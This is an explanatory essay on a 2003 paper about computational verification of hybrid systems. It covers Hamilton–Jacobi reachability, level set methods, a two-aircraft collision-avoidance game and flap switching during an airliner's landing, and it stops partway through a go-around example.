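# Tomlin, Mitchell, Bayen and Oishi's 2003 paper on the verification of hybrid systems

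## Safety as a question of reachable states

*Computational Techniques for the Verification of Hybrid Systems* is a paper about proving that an automated system, such as an aircraft's autopilot, will stay out of dangerous situations. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in July 2003. Claire Tomlin, who taught aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University, wrote it with Ian Mitchell, a computer scientist who had recently finished his doctorate there, and two Stanford doctoral students, Alexandre Bayen and Meeko Oishi.

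Their central claim was that engineers could now use a computer both to verify that an automatic control scheme is safe and to design a safe one, provided the system has only a few continuous variables, such as speed, heading and altitude. Four years later, in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, Mitchell still knew of no demonstration of this type of method much beyond four variables. Within that limit, the 2003 method computes every situation from which an accident can still follow, which testing cannot do because each test checks only one particular flight.

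### Hybrid systems

A hybrid system has a state that changes continuously, according to differential equations, and also jumps between discrete settings called modes. An autopilot is the standard example. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* (Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry, 2000), the direct forerunner of the 2003 paper, described a simplified autopilot with five modes. In the first, the throttle can move in both directions, so the autopilot can use thrust and pitch to control speed and angle of climb together. Once the throttle hits its limit, the autopilot can adjust only pitch, so it has to control either speed or angle of climb. The remaining modes involve altitude in a similar way.

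In symbols, the state is a pair (*q*, *x*), where *q* is the mode and *x* is a list of real numbers. Within a mode, *x* changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*q*, *x*, *u*, *d*).

Here *u* is the control input, such as thrust, which the controller or pilot chooses. The disturbance *d*, such as wind or the turning of another aircraft, is bounded, but the controller cannot choose it. A second set of rules specifies when the system may stay in a mode, when it must leave, and what values *x* takes after a jump. The controller triggers some jumps and the environment triggers others.

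Before the 1990s, two fields each had part of what this kind of verification requires. Computer scientists had model checking, which searches all the states of a chip or a communication protocol for a path to a forbidden one. The search works because the number of states is finite, whereas an aircraft's speed and heading vary continuously. Alur and Dill (1994) pointed out in *A theory of timed automata* that models that leave out real time are poorly suited to the controllers of "airplanes and toasters".

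Control engineers had handled continuous motion for decades, but they mostly asked different questions about it from those asked in verification. According to Maler's *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014), verification covers everything that happens on the way to a steady state as well as the steady state itself, and it describes disturbances as a set of possibilities, without probabilities. It must also produce a result that a computer can use, such as a set of states that a program can test for overlap with a forbidden region. Switching makes verification harder because the pencil-and-paper methods of control theory have limited application to systems that change their equations midway.

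### Where the idea came from

Treating the disturbance as an opponent goes back to Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation from 1948 to 1954. RAND worked for the US Air Force, and one problem it studied was how a missile should chase an aircraft. According to MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, for every scheme the staff proposed, someone could think of a way to evade it. Isaacs concluded that the question had no answer unless one also asked how the aircraft could best evade the missile. His first report, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), includes the problem of a driver trying to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot.

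Isaacs's colleagues found the work too hard or not rigorous enough, and a mathematical journal rejected it. According to Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, the theory stayed in internal RAND papers until 1965, when Isaacs's book *Differential Games* appeared. In a differential game, two players with opposite aims steer the same differential equations. In the safety problem, the controller corresponds to the pedestrian, the disturbance to the driver, and an accident to a capture.

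Logicians developed a discrete version separately. Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1962, and others solved it by the early 1970s. The solution, as Tomlin and colleagues presented it in 2000, starts with all acceptable states and removes every state where, whatever the controller does, the environment can respond in a way that leads outside the set. It repeats this on the smaller set until a pass removes nothing. A finite machine has finitely many states, so the process must end, and the remaining states form the largest set in which the controller can keep the system forever.

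With continuous variables, the loop may never end, and much work in the 1990s went into finding out when it does end. Alur and Dill gave a first positive answer for timed automata, which are finite-state machines with resettable clocks that all run at the same rate. The clocks take infinitely many values, but Alur and Dill sorted these into finitely many groups that behave alike, so a program can always determine whether a state is reachable.

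Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, looked for the limits of decidability. They showed that an algorithm can always determine whether a system reaches a forbidden state when its variables change at any rate within fixed bounds, such as a tank's water level falling by 2 to 4 centimetres a second. Their result requires that the system never compares two variables with different bounds, and that a variable takes a fresh value whenever its bounds change. But if a timed automaton has even one stopwatch, which is a clock that can pause, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it reaches a forbidden state.

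The equations of flight are far more complicated than those of a stopwatch, so anyone verifying an autopilot had no general guarantee that the computation would finish. In practice, they had to accept approximate answers over a limited period.

In 2000, Tomlin and colleagues kept the logicians' loop for the jumps between modes and modeled the behavior within each mode as one of Isaacs's games, using a partial differential equation (the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation) to describe the outcome. They worked through three examples that were small enough to solve without heavy computation: two aircraft avoiding each other, an airliner at cruising speed, and automated cars on a highway. They also reported a first program for the general case, which took about 75 minutes for each pass of the loop on a grid of some 90,000 points. The theory was largely in place by then, and the 2003 paper is mostly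 about the computing.

### Reaching forward and reaching backward

The method starts from a target set, which contains the states that someone has declared unsafe in advance, such as two aircraft closer together than a set distance. (The name is a little perverse, since this is a target only for the opponent.) One can then look for trouble in two directions. The forward reachable set contains all the states that the system can get to from its initial states. The backward reachable set contains all the states from which the disturbance can force the system into the target set whatever the control does. For a target set *T*, and leaving the modes aside,

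backward reachable set = { *x* : for every control *u* there is a disturbance *d* that brings the system from *x* into *T* }.

The control is chosen first and the disturbance can respond to it, which gives the disturbance the advantage, although neither can depend on the other's future values. Tomlin and colleagues chose this order because any error it causes is on the cautious side. The safe set is everything outside the backward reachable set. From any state in the safe set, some control keeps the system out of the target set whatever the disturbance does. On a slide, Mitchell (2007) asked which states are "doomed to become unsafe".

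The safety test follows directly: the system is safe if its backward reachable set does not overlap its initial states.

Running many simulations cannot prove that a system is safe, because each run follows only one starting state and one course of the disturbance. A run that ends in the target set proves the system unsafe, and Mitchell notes that this is how engineers usually find out. A run that ends elsewhere leaves uncountably many others unchecked. A reachability computation covers all the runs together by moving the whole set of possible states forward or backward one small step at a time. Maler compares this to searching a tree level by level instead of one branch at a time. Each step takes far more computation than a step of an ordinary simulation.

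Mitchell proved that forward and backward reachable sets lead to the same conclusion about safety if every input is a disturbance, so either can be used. When a controller chooses the input, only the backward set is reliable.

In one example, a point moves to the right at speed 1 while the controller picks any vertical speed between −1 and 1. The point starts somewhere in a box that runs from 0 to 2 horizontally and from −2 to 2 vertically. The unsafe box runs from 5 to 7 horizontally and from −4 to 4 vertically. A point that starts at (2, 0) reaches the unsafe box's left edge after 3 units of time. It can move at most 3 up or down in that time and would need to move more than 4 to clear a corner, so it can't avoid the box.

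The matching forward construction collects the positions that some trajectory from the starting box will occupy no matter which input the controller picks. This set shrinks by one unit at the top and one at the bottom per unit of time. It reaches no further right than 4 before it vanishes after 2 units of time, so it never touches the unsafe box, and the forward test would pass a system that is certain to fail. With a taller starting box and a shorter unsafe box, the test would instead raise a false alarm. These errors arise because the forward definition fixes the input before the starting state, while a real controller picks its input from a starting state it already has. Working backward from the unsafe box corrects the order. The doomed region narrows to the left and ends at 1, so it correctly overlaps the starting box.

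### A car, a wall and three regions

A simpler example, which is not in the paper, illustrates the idea. A car drives straight at a wall. Its state is its distance from the wall and its speed *v*, the control input is the brake, and the target set contains every state in which the car touches the wall while still moving. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 20 m/s, with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², that is 400/10 = 40 metres. Any state closer to the wall at that speed is unsafe, even if the car has not yet reached the wall, because it will hit the wall even under full braking. From 39 metres, it would do so at about 3 m/s.

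A wet road adds a disturbance, since full braking may then deliver as little as 4 m/s². The stopping distance grows to 400/8 = 50 metres, and the backward reachable set grows with it. In a simulation with good brakes, a car 45 metres from the wall stops with 5 metres to spare. On the wet road it hits the wall at more than 6 m/s. An engineer who ran a thousand simulations with good brakes would see the car stop in time in every one, but would not have proved that it is safe.

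The same computation also yields a controller, for which the 2003 paper gives a rule with three regions. Well inside the safe set, the controller may apply any control. At the boundary, it must apply the control that is best against the worst disturbance. Outside the safe set, no control is guaranteed to keep the system safe. For the car at 20 m/s, the driver may accelerate, coast or brake while the wall is comfortably more than 50 metres away, and must brake fully at 50 metres. Below 50 metres, full braking is still sensible but is not guaranteed to prevent a collision, though between 40 and 50 metres it will work if the road is dry.

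Tomlin and colleagues called a controller of this kind "least restrictive" because it rules out only the controls it must to keep the system safe. The remaining choices can be made for passenger comfort and fuel economy. Their version was slightly looser at the boundary, where it allowed any control that did not push the state outward. For the cruising airliner, this usually left a range of thrust or pitch settings. In the corner where the aircraft is slow and climbing steeply, it allowed only full thrust with the nose as low as the limits permit. Engineers later built devices called safety filters on the same principle.

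### What has to be true first

Mitchell first defines safety analysis as a question about a system, then says it is more accurately about the mathematical model that represents the system, so the proof applies only to the model. In the car's model, the brakes act instantly. If the real brakes take half a second to act, a car moving at 20 m/s travels another 10 metres, and the 50-metre boundary is wrong.

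Models can also go wrong in less obvious ways. When Tomlin and colleagues applied their full procedure to the cruising airliner, it classified the entire permitted range of speeds and climb angles as safe. They knew this was wrong because they had just calculated that no control could keep the aircraft safe in certain corners of that range. Their model set no minimum time in each mode, so the simulated autopilot could switch modes infinitely often in zero time and the aircraft would never leave the range. They fixed this by requiring a minimum stay in each mode. They caught the mistake because the example was small enough to check another way, which may not be possible with a larger system.

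Someone also has to supply correct bounds on the disturbance. If ice cuts the braking to 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres to stop, and the guarantee at 50 metres no longer holds. Bounds can also be too wide to be useful. If they allow for complete brake failure, no distance is safe for a moving car. Since the method attaches no probabilities to disturbances, it treats a rare event inside the bounds the same as an ordinary one.

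Finally, someone has to specify the unsafe set. For aircraft separation this is fairly easy, because aviation rules already state a distance. It is harder when the goal is for something good to happen eventually. Tomlin and colleagues left such goals out of their analysis, so a car that never moves would count as safe. Even a small change to the unsafe set can change the result. In their highway example, one tight group of automated cars follows another, and the rear group must never hit the front one. In the worst case, the front group brakes as hard as it can, and the rear group's best response is to do the same. If the designers decide to allow a gentle bump between the groups, maximum braking may no longer be the best strategy for either group.

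## Level sets and the two-aircraft example

A car braking toward a wall has a formula for its stopping distance, so its unsafe region can be drawn by hand. Most systems have no such formula, and a computer needs a way to store a region of any shape and let it grow. The 2003 paper used level set methods, which Stanley Osher and James Sethian introduced in 1988 to track moving fronts. A level set function *φ* gives every state a number that is negative inside the region, zero on its boundary and positive outside. For two aircraft that must stay 5 units apart, *φ* can start as the separation minus 5. The program changes only the numbers, and the boundary moves with them. If two parts of the region grow into each other, they merge without special handling.

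### The equation

The computation starts at time 0, when *φ* describes the target set, and runs backward. Let *p* be the gradient of *φ*, meaning its slope in each direction. If the state moves with velocity *f*, the value of *φ* along its path changes at the rate *p*·*f* because of that motion. The controller tries to make this rate as large as possible and the disturbance tries to make it as small as possible, which gives a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

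*H*(*x*, *p*) = max over *u* of min over *d* of *p*·*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*).

Let *φ*(*x*, *t*) be the final value if the game starts from *x* at time *t* and both sides play as well as possible. Along the path of best play, *φ* can't change, because it is already the final result. Its rate of change along that path is ∂*φ*/∂*t* + *H*, so this sum must be zero, which is the basic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs (HJI) equation. A small step backward in time therefore adds *H* times the length of the step to *φ*. Where *H* is negative, *φ* falls, and states just outside the boundary join the unsafe region.

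The basic equation has a flaw for safety work, because it looks only at where the state is at time 0. An aircraft could fly into the collision zone, come out the other side before time 0, and count as safe. The corrected equation is

∂*φ*/∂*t* + min[0, *H*] = 0.

Where *H* is positive, the minimum is zero and *φ* does not change. *φ* never increases as the computation runs backward in time, so a state that has become unsafe stays unsafe.

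Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that this equation gives the right set by giving the disturbance a fictitious extra input, which multiplies the velocity of the whole system by any number from 0 to 1. If the disturbance chooses 0 at the moment of collision, the system stays there until the end of the time horizon. The disturbance's best choice is 1 where *H* is negative and 0 where *H* is positive, which gives the term min[0, *H*].

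The order of max and min means that the disturbance is chosen after the control input. Suppose *p*·*f* were the product *ud*, with each input either −1 or +1. If *d* is chosen after *u*, it can always take the opposite sign and make the product −1, so the unsafe region grows. If *u* were chosen second, it could always match *d*, and the region would not grow. A real controller usually reacts to the current state, which fits neither order exactly, so Mitchell and colleagues kept to the cautious order. This makes the results somewhat pessimistic, particularly when *d* stands for an unknown constant such as an aircraft's weight, because the method lets that constant change from moment to moment during the flight.

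### Setting up the pursuit

The 2003 paper's first example has two aircraft at the same altitude. One, the evader, tries to avoid a collision, and the other, the pursuer, tries to cause one. The pursuer is a worst-case assumption, since an evader that can escape it can also escape an aircraft that merely turns the wrong way. Game theorists call the problem the game of two identical cars.

Two positions and two headings make six variables. Only the relative position and heading matter, so three are enough. Put the evader at the origin, facing along the positive *x*₁ axis. The pursuer is then at (*x*₁, *x*₂), with heading *x*₃ relative to the evader. Both fly at speed *v*, the evader turns at rate *u* and the pursuer at rate *d*:

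d*x*₁/d*t* = −*v* + *v* cos *x*₃ + *u* *x*₂

d*x*₂/d*t* = *v* sin *x*₃ − *u* *x*₁

d*x*₃/d*t* = *d* − *u*.

The −*v* is there because the evader's own motion brings everything ahead of it closer. The terms with cosine and sine are the pursuer's motion, and the terms *u* *x*₂ and −*u* *x*₁ appear because the axes turn with the evader. Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, set the speed and the collision distance to 5 and limited both turn rates to between −1 and 1. With those limits,

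*H* = −*p*₁*v* + *p*₁*v* cos *x*₃ + *p*₂*v* sin *x*₃ + |*p*₁*x*₂ − *p*₂*x*₁ − *p*₃| − |*p*₃|.

The first absolute value comes from the evader's best turn and the second from the pursuer's. Each aircraft does best by turning as hard as it can, left or right, unless the expression inside the corresponding absolute value is zero.

### Where the unsafe region grows

At the start, the boundary is a circle of radius 5 around the evader, the same at every relative heading. On this circle, *p* points directly away from the evader, and both absolute values are zero. A turn has no immediate effect on how fast the separation changes. With these numbers, *H* on the circle reduces to *x*₁(cos *x*₃ − 1) + *x*₂ sin *x*₃.

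| Relative heading *x*₃ | Pursuer ahead | Pursuer to the left | Pursuer behind | Pursuer to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same direction) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π/2 (crossing to the left) | −5 | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| π (opposite directions) | −10 | 0 | +10 | 0 |

In the bottom row, a pursuer directly ahead with heading π is flying straight at the evader, so *p* = (1, 0, 0) and *H* = −*v* − *v* = −2*v*, or −10. The boundary moves outward at the closing speed of the two aircraft, and after 0.1 units of time it is about 6 units ahead instead of 5. A pursuer directly behind with heading π is flying away. Here *p* = (−1, 0, 0) and *H* = +2*v*, so the minimum is zero and the boundary does not move. Without the minimum, it would move inward, and the unsafe region would lose states in which the aircraft have already collided.

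The region's growth ahead of the evader slows once the aircraft have time to turn, but the region still gets quite long. Suppose the pursuer starts head-on and mirrors every turn the evader makes, so the two stay symmetric about a line halfway between them. At speed 5 and turn rate 1, each aircraft's tightest circle has a radius of 5. However hard the evader turns, it moves at least 5 units toward the line, and so does the pursuer. If they start 15 units apart, they end up within 5 of each other, which counts as a collision. So the head-on part of the region reaches at least 15 units ahead. It stops short of 20, where Mitchell ended a grid chosen to hold the whole final region with room to spare.

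At relative heading 0 the region never grows, because the evader can copy every turn of the pursuer and keep the separation constant. Plotted with heading as the vertical axis, the computed set is a column of radius 5 with a large, sharp-edged bulge on its forward side. The set stops growing after about 2.6 units of time, so it also covers all later collisions.

The evader uses the same function to steer. Under the three-region rule, it needs to act only when the pursuer reaches the boundary, and must then turn at full rate, to the left if *p*₁*x*₂ − *p*₂*x*₁ − *p*₃ is positive and to the right if it is negative. In *Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation*, Mitchell (2004) describes a demonstration in which the evader's goal is to head east and the pursuer keeps turning toward it. A filter alters the evader's turns so that the pursuer never enters the unsafe region.

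### Kinks and grids

The sharp edges are a problem because the equation uses the slope of *φ*, and *φ* has no single slope at a kink. In one of Mitchell's simpler tests, a point falls toward a disc and can slide left or right to dodge it. If it slides as fast as it falls, the region where collision is unavoidable is the disc plus a pointed cap, whose tip is about 1.41 radii above the centre. At the tip, dodging left and dodging right are equally good, and the slope of *φ* jumps from one side to the other. Mathematicians handle such kinks with the viscosity solution, which can be thought of as the result of adding a little smoothing to the equation and then letting the smoothing shrink to zero. This solution is continuous, unique and well defined at kinks.

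The program approximates it by storing *φ* at the points of a fixed grid. At each point it estimates the slopes from neighbouring values, works out *H*, changes *φ* by a small amount and repeats. It estimates each slope separately from the left and from the right, and near a kink it favours the neighbours that give the smoothest estimate. It also adds a little artificial smoothing to damp false ripples and keep the calculation stable, but too much rounds off corners that should be sharp.

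With 100 intervals along the longest side, the two-aircraft grid has nearly 800,000 points. Doubling the resolution multiplies the number of points by eight and doubles the number of time steps, so the computation takes sixteen times as much work. With 100 points per variable, a six-variable grid would have a trillion points.

### Polyhedra and ellipsoids

Other researchers avoided this problem by storing the set as a simple shape. CheckMate and Coho used polyhedra (regions bounded by flat faces), and VeriSHIFT used ellipsoids. An ellipsoid takes only 9 numbers to store in three dimensions and 27 in six. These tools also round outward, so the stored shape is certain to contain the true set.

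Curved motion bends a polyhedron's flat faces, so the program must fit a new polyhedron around the result. Even for fairly simple linear equations, only approximate methods are known for moving a set forward, according to Doyen, Frehse and colleagues (2018) in *Verification of Hybrid Systems*. The motion in the two-aircraft game is nonlinear because it depends on the sine and cosine of the heading, and the game also has an opponent. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the polyhedral tools could not handle an opponent, and that the ellipsoidal methods could do so only for linear motion. They acknowledged that such tools might handle many variables better, but knew of no published analysis with more than six.

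A grid can store a set with dents or holes as easily as it can store a ball, and Mitchell tested one target shaped like a doughnut. Level sets were therefore a strong choice in 2003 for the two-aircraft problem, since it has three variables, nonlinear motion and an opponent, but they were unusable for a system with ten variables.

A closer alternative came from viability theory, a branch of mathematics about keeping a system within limits. Its methods also use grids and allow nonlinear motion with an opponent, and some versions guarantee which side of the true boundary their errors fall on. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that HJI programs did not yet offer this guarantee. But their method located the boundary more finely than the grid spacing and gave useful information outside the unsafe region, where the viability methods gave none.

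### The theorem and its correction

That choice matters because the 2003 paper is about verification, and this kind of verification needs both a correct theorem connecting the equation to the unsafe set and a correct computer solution of the equation.

The theorem was still under review when the 2003 paper appeared. The journal received the manuscript in January 2002 and published it in July 2005, after three revisions. The group had already tried two other versions. In their 2000 paper, Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry applied the minimum only inside the target set, which could make *φ* jump and was hard to compute accurately. The second version solved the basic equation and took the minimum afterwards. It was faster, but it turned out to be unsound for some problems with a nonconvex target set or Hamiltonian. Under the published theorem, which covers those problems too, the unsafe set is exactly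 the set of states where *φ* is zero or negative.

In July 2026, Hirsch, McEneaney, Tomlin and two colleagues showed in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that this theorem was missing a condition. For each state and control, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, meaning that if it can produce two velocities, it can also produce every velocity on the line segment between them.

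In their counterexample, a point moves upward at speed 1 and sideways at speed *u* + *d*. The control *u* ranges from −1 to 1, but *d* must be either −1 or +1. The unsafe set is the single point (0, 0), and the system starts directly below it. By switching rapidly, the disturbance can hold the system arbitrarily close to a collision course, so *φ* is zero and the 2005 theorem classifies the starting state as unsafe. But the controller can always escape. It keeps *u* = 0 until *d* has pushed the point slightly to one side, which must happen because *d* is never zero, and then pushes at full strength in the same direction. The disturbance can at most cancel that push, so it can never bring the point back.

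Omitting the extra condition has little effect, because the proof by Hirsch and colleagues implies that a positive *φ* still guarantees safety and a negative *φ* still means danger. Only states where *φ* is exactly zero are in doubt, and the 2005 theorem treats those conservatively. In the two-aircraft game, the condition holds anyway, because the pursuer can choose any turn rate between its limits and this rate enters the equations linearly.

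Hirsch and colleagues also corrected a 2015 theorem on problems in which the controller has to reach a goal. The theorem counted some boundary states as wins for the controller when the disturbance can keep it from the goal, which is an error in the dangerous direction. The remedy is to exclude the boundary from a goal and include it in an unsafe set, so a separation of exactly 5 units counts as a collision. They then proved a general theorem that covers both kinds of problem over a finite time. They did not think the errors should be of "immediate concern to the practitioner", which seems right, since a numerical grid is too coarse to resolve a boundary with no thickness.

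### Numerical error

The two-aircraft game was a good test of the computer's solution because the exact answer was known. A. W. Merz had solved the game mathematically in 1972 with the pursuer at the origin, and Mitchell reworked his solution to put the evader there. Mitchell then generated 238,597 points on the true boundary and looked up the computed *φ* at each one. The value should be zero, and any other value is roughly how far off the computed boundary is.

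The average error was less than 3% of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell. On the finest grid for which Mitchell gave figures, the largest error was 0.206 units, or about 380 metres if the 5 units stand for the 5 nautical miles that air traffic rules require. A simpler program was much less accurate, with average errors of nearly one cell and a largest error of more than two cells. Its errors were mostly around the sharp edge of the bulge.

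These results are good, but they do not guarantee safety. Mitchell and colleagues stated that they had aimed for the most accurate answer rather than an overapproximation, and that "the error may be of either sign". The method could therefore classify a state just inside the unsafe region as safe. This was the main objection for users of polyhedra, ellipsoids or viability methods, since a proof of safety has to hold for every state.

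In 2007, André Platzer and Edmund Clarke raised a more general form of the objection in *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking*, one that applied to numerical methods in general and not only to level sets. Clarke was one of the inventors of model checking, and Platzer works on proving hybrid systems safe by formal logic. They pointed out that a numerical program can evaluate a system's motion at only finitely many points, and that anything might happen between them. They proved that without further knowledge, no such program can determine even one step of continuous motion with certainty.

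Platzer and Clarke also offered a solution to this problem. If the motion provably never changes faster than some rate *b*, the error between grid points is at most *b* times the grid spacing, plus the error of the calculation at those points. Even without such a bound, a program can make the probability of a wrong verdict as small as desired under mild assumptions. They applied their methods to the same equations of relative flight, with a 5-mile protected zone, and found that a classical collision-avoidance manoeuvre was unsafe when realistic curves replaced several of the instant turns in simpler models. They proposed a modified roundabout manoeuvre instead.

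A level set program meets only part of this requirement. It is often possible to bound how steeply *φ* changes between grid points, but the 2005 program gave no certified bound on its error at the points. An engineer could enlarge the computed region by a cell or two for safety. Merz's solution shows how large that margin should be in the two-aircraft game, but for a new problem with no exact solution, the engineer has to judge the margin from experience.

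The objection is still current. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, ran an existing level set program on a similar aircraft problem in which only the evader can turn. With a collision radius of 1 and a grid spacing of 0.3, the program's unsafe set omitted states that it included at a spacing of 0.03.

Their alternative computes a lower and an upper bound on the true value across each grid cell. If the lower bound is positive, the whole cell is safe. If the upper bound is zero or negative, the whole cell is unsafe, provided the controller has only finitely many possible inputs and the program has tried them all. The program splits the undecided cells and tries again, and it counts any that remain at the end as unsafe. This gives the guarantee that the 2005 method lacked, but for an easier problem. The system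 has no opponent and moves in separate time steps, so a brief collision between two steps would not count. Each round of splitting also multiplies the number of cells, and the running time grows almost in proportion to that number.

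## Mode switches and the landing airliner

The two-aircraft game has a single mode, but a landing airliner has several because its equations of motion change whenever the pilot extends the flaps. A state that is unsafe at one flap setting may be safe at the next. To find the safe set for the whole landing, the 2003 paper used an algorithm that Tomlin and colleagues had published in 2000. The algorithm treats a switch between modes as a possible escape if the controller can trigger it and as a possible threat if the disturbance can.

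### Jumps as escapes and threats

Let *K* be the set of states that still count as safe. The controllable predecessor, Pre₁(*K*), contains the states in *K* from which the controller can force a jump into *K* whatever the disturbance does. The uncontrollable predecessor, Pre₂, contains everything outside *K*, plus any state in *K* where, for every control, some disturbance can cause a jump out of *K*. The definitions are deliberately asymmetric, counting a jump as an escape only if the controller can force it but as a threat if it is possible at all.

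Between jumps, the state moves continuously, and the algorithm uses a reach-avoid operator. Reach(*G*, *E*) is the set of states from which the disturbance can drive the system into *G* before it touches *E*, whatever the control does. Here *G* is the danger and *E* is the escape. The algorithm starts with *W*₀, the set of all acceptable states, and repeats

*W*ₖ₊₁ = *W*ₖ minus Reach( Pre₂(outside *W*ₖ), Pre₁(*W*ₖ) )

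until a pass removes nothing.

To compute the reach-avoid set, Tomlin and colleagues solved two Hamilton–Jacobi equations side by side. One expanded the danger set and the other expanded the escape set, and each set stopped growing wherever it met the other. The group later used a simpler method that solves one equation and keeps *φ* from falling below −*φ*ₑ, where *φ*ₑ is a level set function for the escape set. At a state well inside the escape set, where *φ*ₑ is −2, *φ* can't fall below +2, so the state stays safe.

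One of the examples from 2000 shows why the loop needs more than one pass. Two aircraft fly straight until they come within a certain distance of each other. Each then turns 90 degrees to its right, flies a half circle, and resumes its original heading. The controller decides only when the manoeuvre starts. The first pass treats starting it as an escape from any position outside the 5-mile zone, so the algorithm removes nothing from the opening straight mode. It does remove the states in the half circle and the final straight leg that lead directly into the zone. The second pass removes half-circle states that lead to the removed part of the final leg, along with opening positions that had relied on the half-circle states removed in the first pass. The third pass removes opening positions that had relied on the half-circle states removed in the second, and after that nothing changes.

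The final set gives the rule for switching. The aircraft must not start the manoeuvre before one boundary and must start it at another. The set also showed that, from some starting positions, a tight turn could not avoid the conflict but a wider one could, so the designers could find the smallest turning radius that works if the aircraft detect the conflict early enough.

Like other loops over continuous variables, this one may never finish, because each pass may remove a thinner slice than the last. Stopping early is risky because the remaining set may still contain states that a later pass would remove.

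### Flaps on a DC9-30

The landing example avoids this difficulty because the flaps only ever extend. The modes form a chain, so the program can start with the last one and work backward through each mode once.

In 2007, Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues gave a full account of the example for the DC9-30, a twin-engined airliner, in *Aircraft Autolander Safety Analysis Through Optimal Control-Based Reach Set Computation*. At the time, pilots still set the flaps by hand, even when the rest of the landing was automatic. To automate the flaps, a designer would have to know when each change of flap setting is safe.

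The state consists of the speed *V*, the flight path angle *γ* (negative in a descent) and the altitude *z*. With thrust *T*, lift *L*, drag *D*, mass *m* and angle of attack *α*, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the equations are

d*V*/d*t* = (*T* cos *α* − *D*)/*m* − *g* sin *γ*

d*γ*/d*t* = (*T* sin *α* + *L*)/(*mV*) − (*g*/*V*) cos *γ*

d*z*/d*t* = *V* sin *γ*.

Thrust stays at idle, which the model sets at 20% of the maximum, so the angle of attack is the only continuous control. The model includes no wind and no opponent. The flaps can be at 0, 25 or 50 degrees, and each change takes 10 seconds, roughly the time a DC9-30 needs to move them half their full travel. During a change, the model uses the average of the two settings' lift values and the lower of their stall angles.

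The stall speed is the lowest speed at which the wing can carry the aircraft's weight. At speed *V*, the most lift the wing can produce is the weight times (*V*/*V*stall)². The last column below gives the result at 83 m/s, the model's upper speed limit, for the stall speeds that Bayen and colleagues list.

| Flaps | Stall speed (m/s) | Most lift at 83 m/s, as a multiple of weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (clean wing) | 79.01 | 1.10 |
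| moving from 0° to 25° | 71.58 | 1.34 |
| 25° | 61.50 | 1.82 |
| moving from 25° to 50° | 60.46 | 1.88 |
| 50° | 57.75 | 2.07 |

With a clean wing, the aircraft has only 4 m/s between stalling and breaking the speed limit, and even at the limit it has just 10% of its weight in spare lift for levelling off. (Bayen and colleagues also state a recommended minimum speed of 1.3 times the stall speed. For the clean wing that would be about 103 m/s, well above the limit, so their clean-wing results must rest on a lower minimum.)

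The program treats the fully extended flaps as a one-mode problem, and the computation converges after about 15 seconds of simulated time. During a 10-second flap change, the aircraft has to stay within the limits and finish inside the next mode's safe set. The published computation errs slightly on the cautious side by also rejecting an aircraft that leaves that set during the 10 seconds but returns in time. For the clean wing and the 25-degree setting, where the pilot may switch at any moment, the program computes a reach-avoid set with the next mode's safe set as the escape.

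Without switching, the safe set for the clean wing extends only a few metres above the ground, so the aircraft can't land safely with the flaps up from any higher state. With switching, the safe set reaches the top of the computed region. The safe set for the 25-degree setting grows only a little, because most of its states were already safe and the aircraft may leave the limits during the 10 seconds before the flaps are fully out. In both modes, the pilot could safely start the next flap change immediately from every safe state.

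Some states stay unsafe at every flap setting. An aircraft too close to its minimum speed stalls almost immediately, and one descending too steeply can't level off before it breaks the limit on its path angle. Close to the ground, the problem is the force of the touchdown. An aircraft flying at 65 m/s on a path of −3 degrees sinks at

65 × sin 3° = 3.4 m/s.

The model limits the descent rate to protect the landing gear. Bayen and colleagues give the limit only as a symbol, but the group used 1.829 m/s (6 feet per second) for a larger airliner, and 3.4 m/s is nearly twice that. At 65 m/s with full flaps, the wing can lift about 27% more than the aircraft's weight, which slows the descent by about 2.6 m/s every second. Slowing from 3.4 to 1.829 m/s therefore takes about 0.6 seconds and 1.6 metres of height. Below that height, the aircraft can't slow enough to avoid a hard landing, and a flap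 change takes 10 seconds, which is too long to help.

### How far the proof goes

Bayen and colleagues say that their proofs hold only within the limits of the model. The model treats the aircraft as a point mass, and they estimated its drag because they had no published coefficients. The model also lets the pilot set the angle of attack directly and instantly, whereas a real pilot moves the elevators and the aircraft takes time to rotate. This simplification errs on the unsafe side, because it gives the modeled pilot more control than a real pilot has.

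They therefore tried a four-dimensional version, in which the angle of attack is part of the state and can change by at most 0.35 radians (20 degrees) a second. They computed it only for full flaps. An aircraft that starts with an angle of attack of 1 degree has too little lift and descends too steeply. At 17 degrees, it either stalls or, if it is fast, begins to climb. In both cases the safe set no longer reaches the ground, though landing is possible from angles in between. The safe set should be smaller than in the simpler model, but the published results don't show by how much, because they also raised the thrust from 20% to 70% of the maximum in the four-dimensional version.

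### Landing or going around

A landing can also end in a go-around, in which the pilot abandons the approach and climbs away, for example because of debris on the runway. The 2003 paper's other landing example came from *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing*, which Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues presented in 2002. They modelled a large airliner and wrote the pilot's procedure as an automaton, a diagram of modes and the permitted jumps between them.

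The aircraft begins in the flare, the last levelling-off before touchdown, with its flaps at 30 degrees and its engines at idle. If the pilot starts a go-around, the flaps move to 20 degrees and the automatic throttle goes to full thrust. Once the aircraft is climbing, the pilot raises the landing gear and the throttle can vary. The aircraft levels off at a set altitude. Without a go-around, the aircraft touches down and rolls out.

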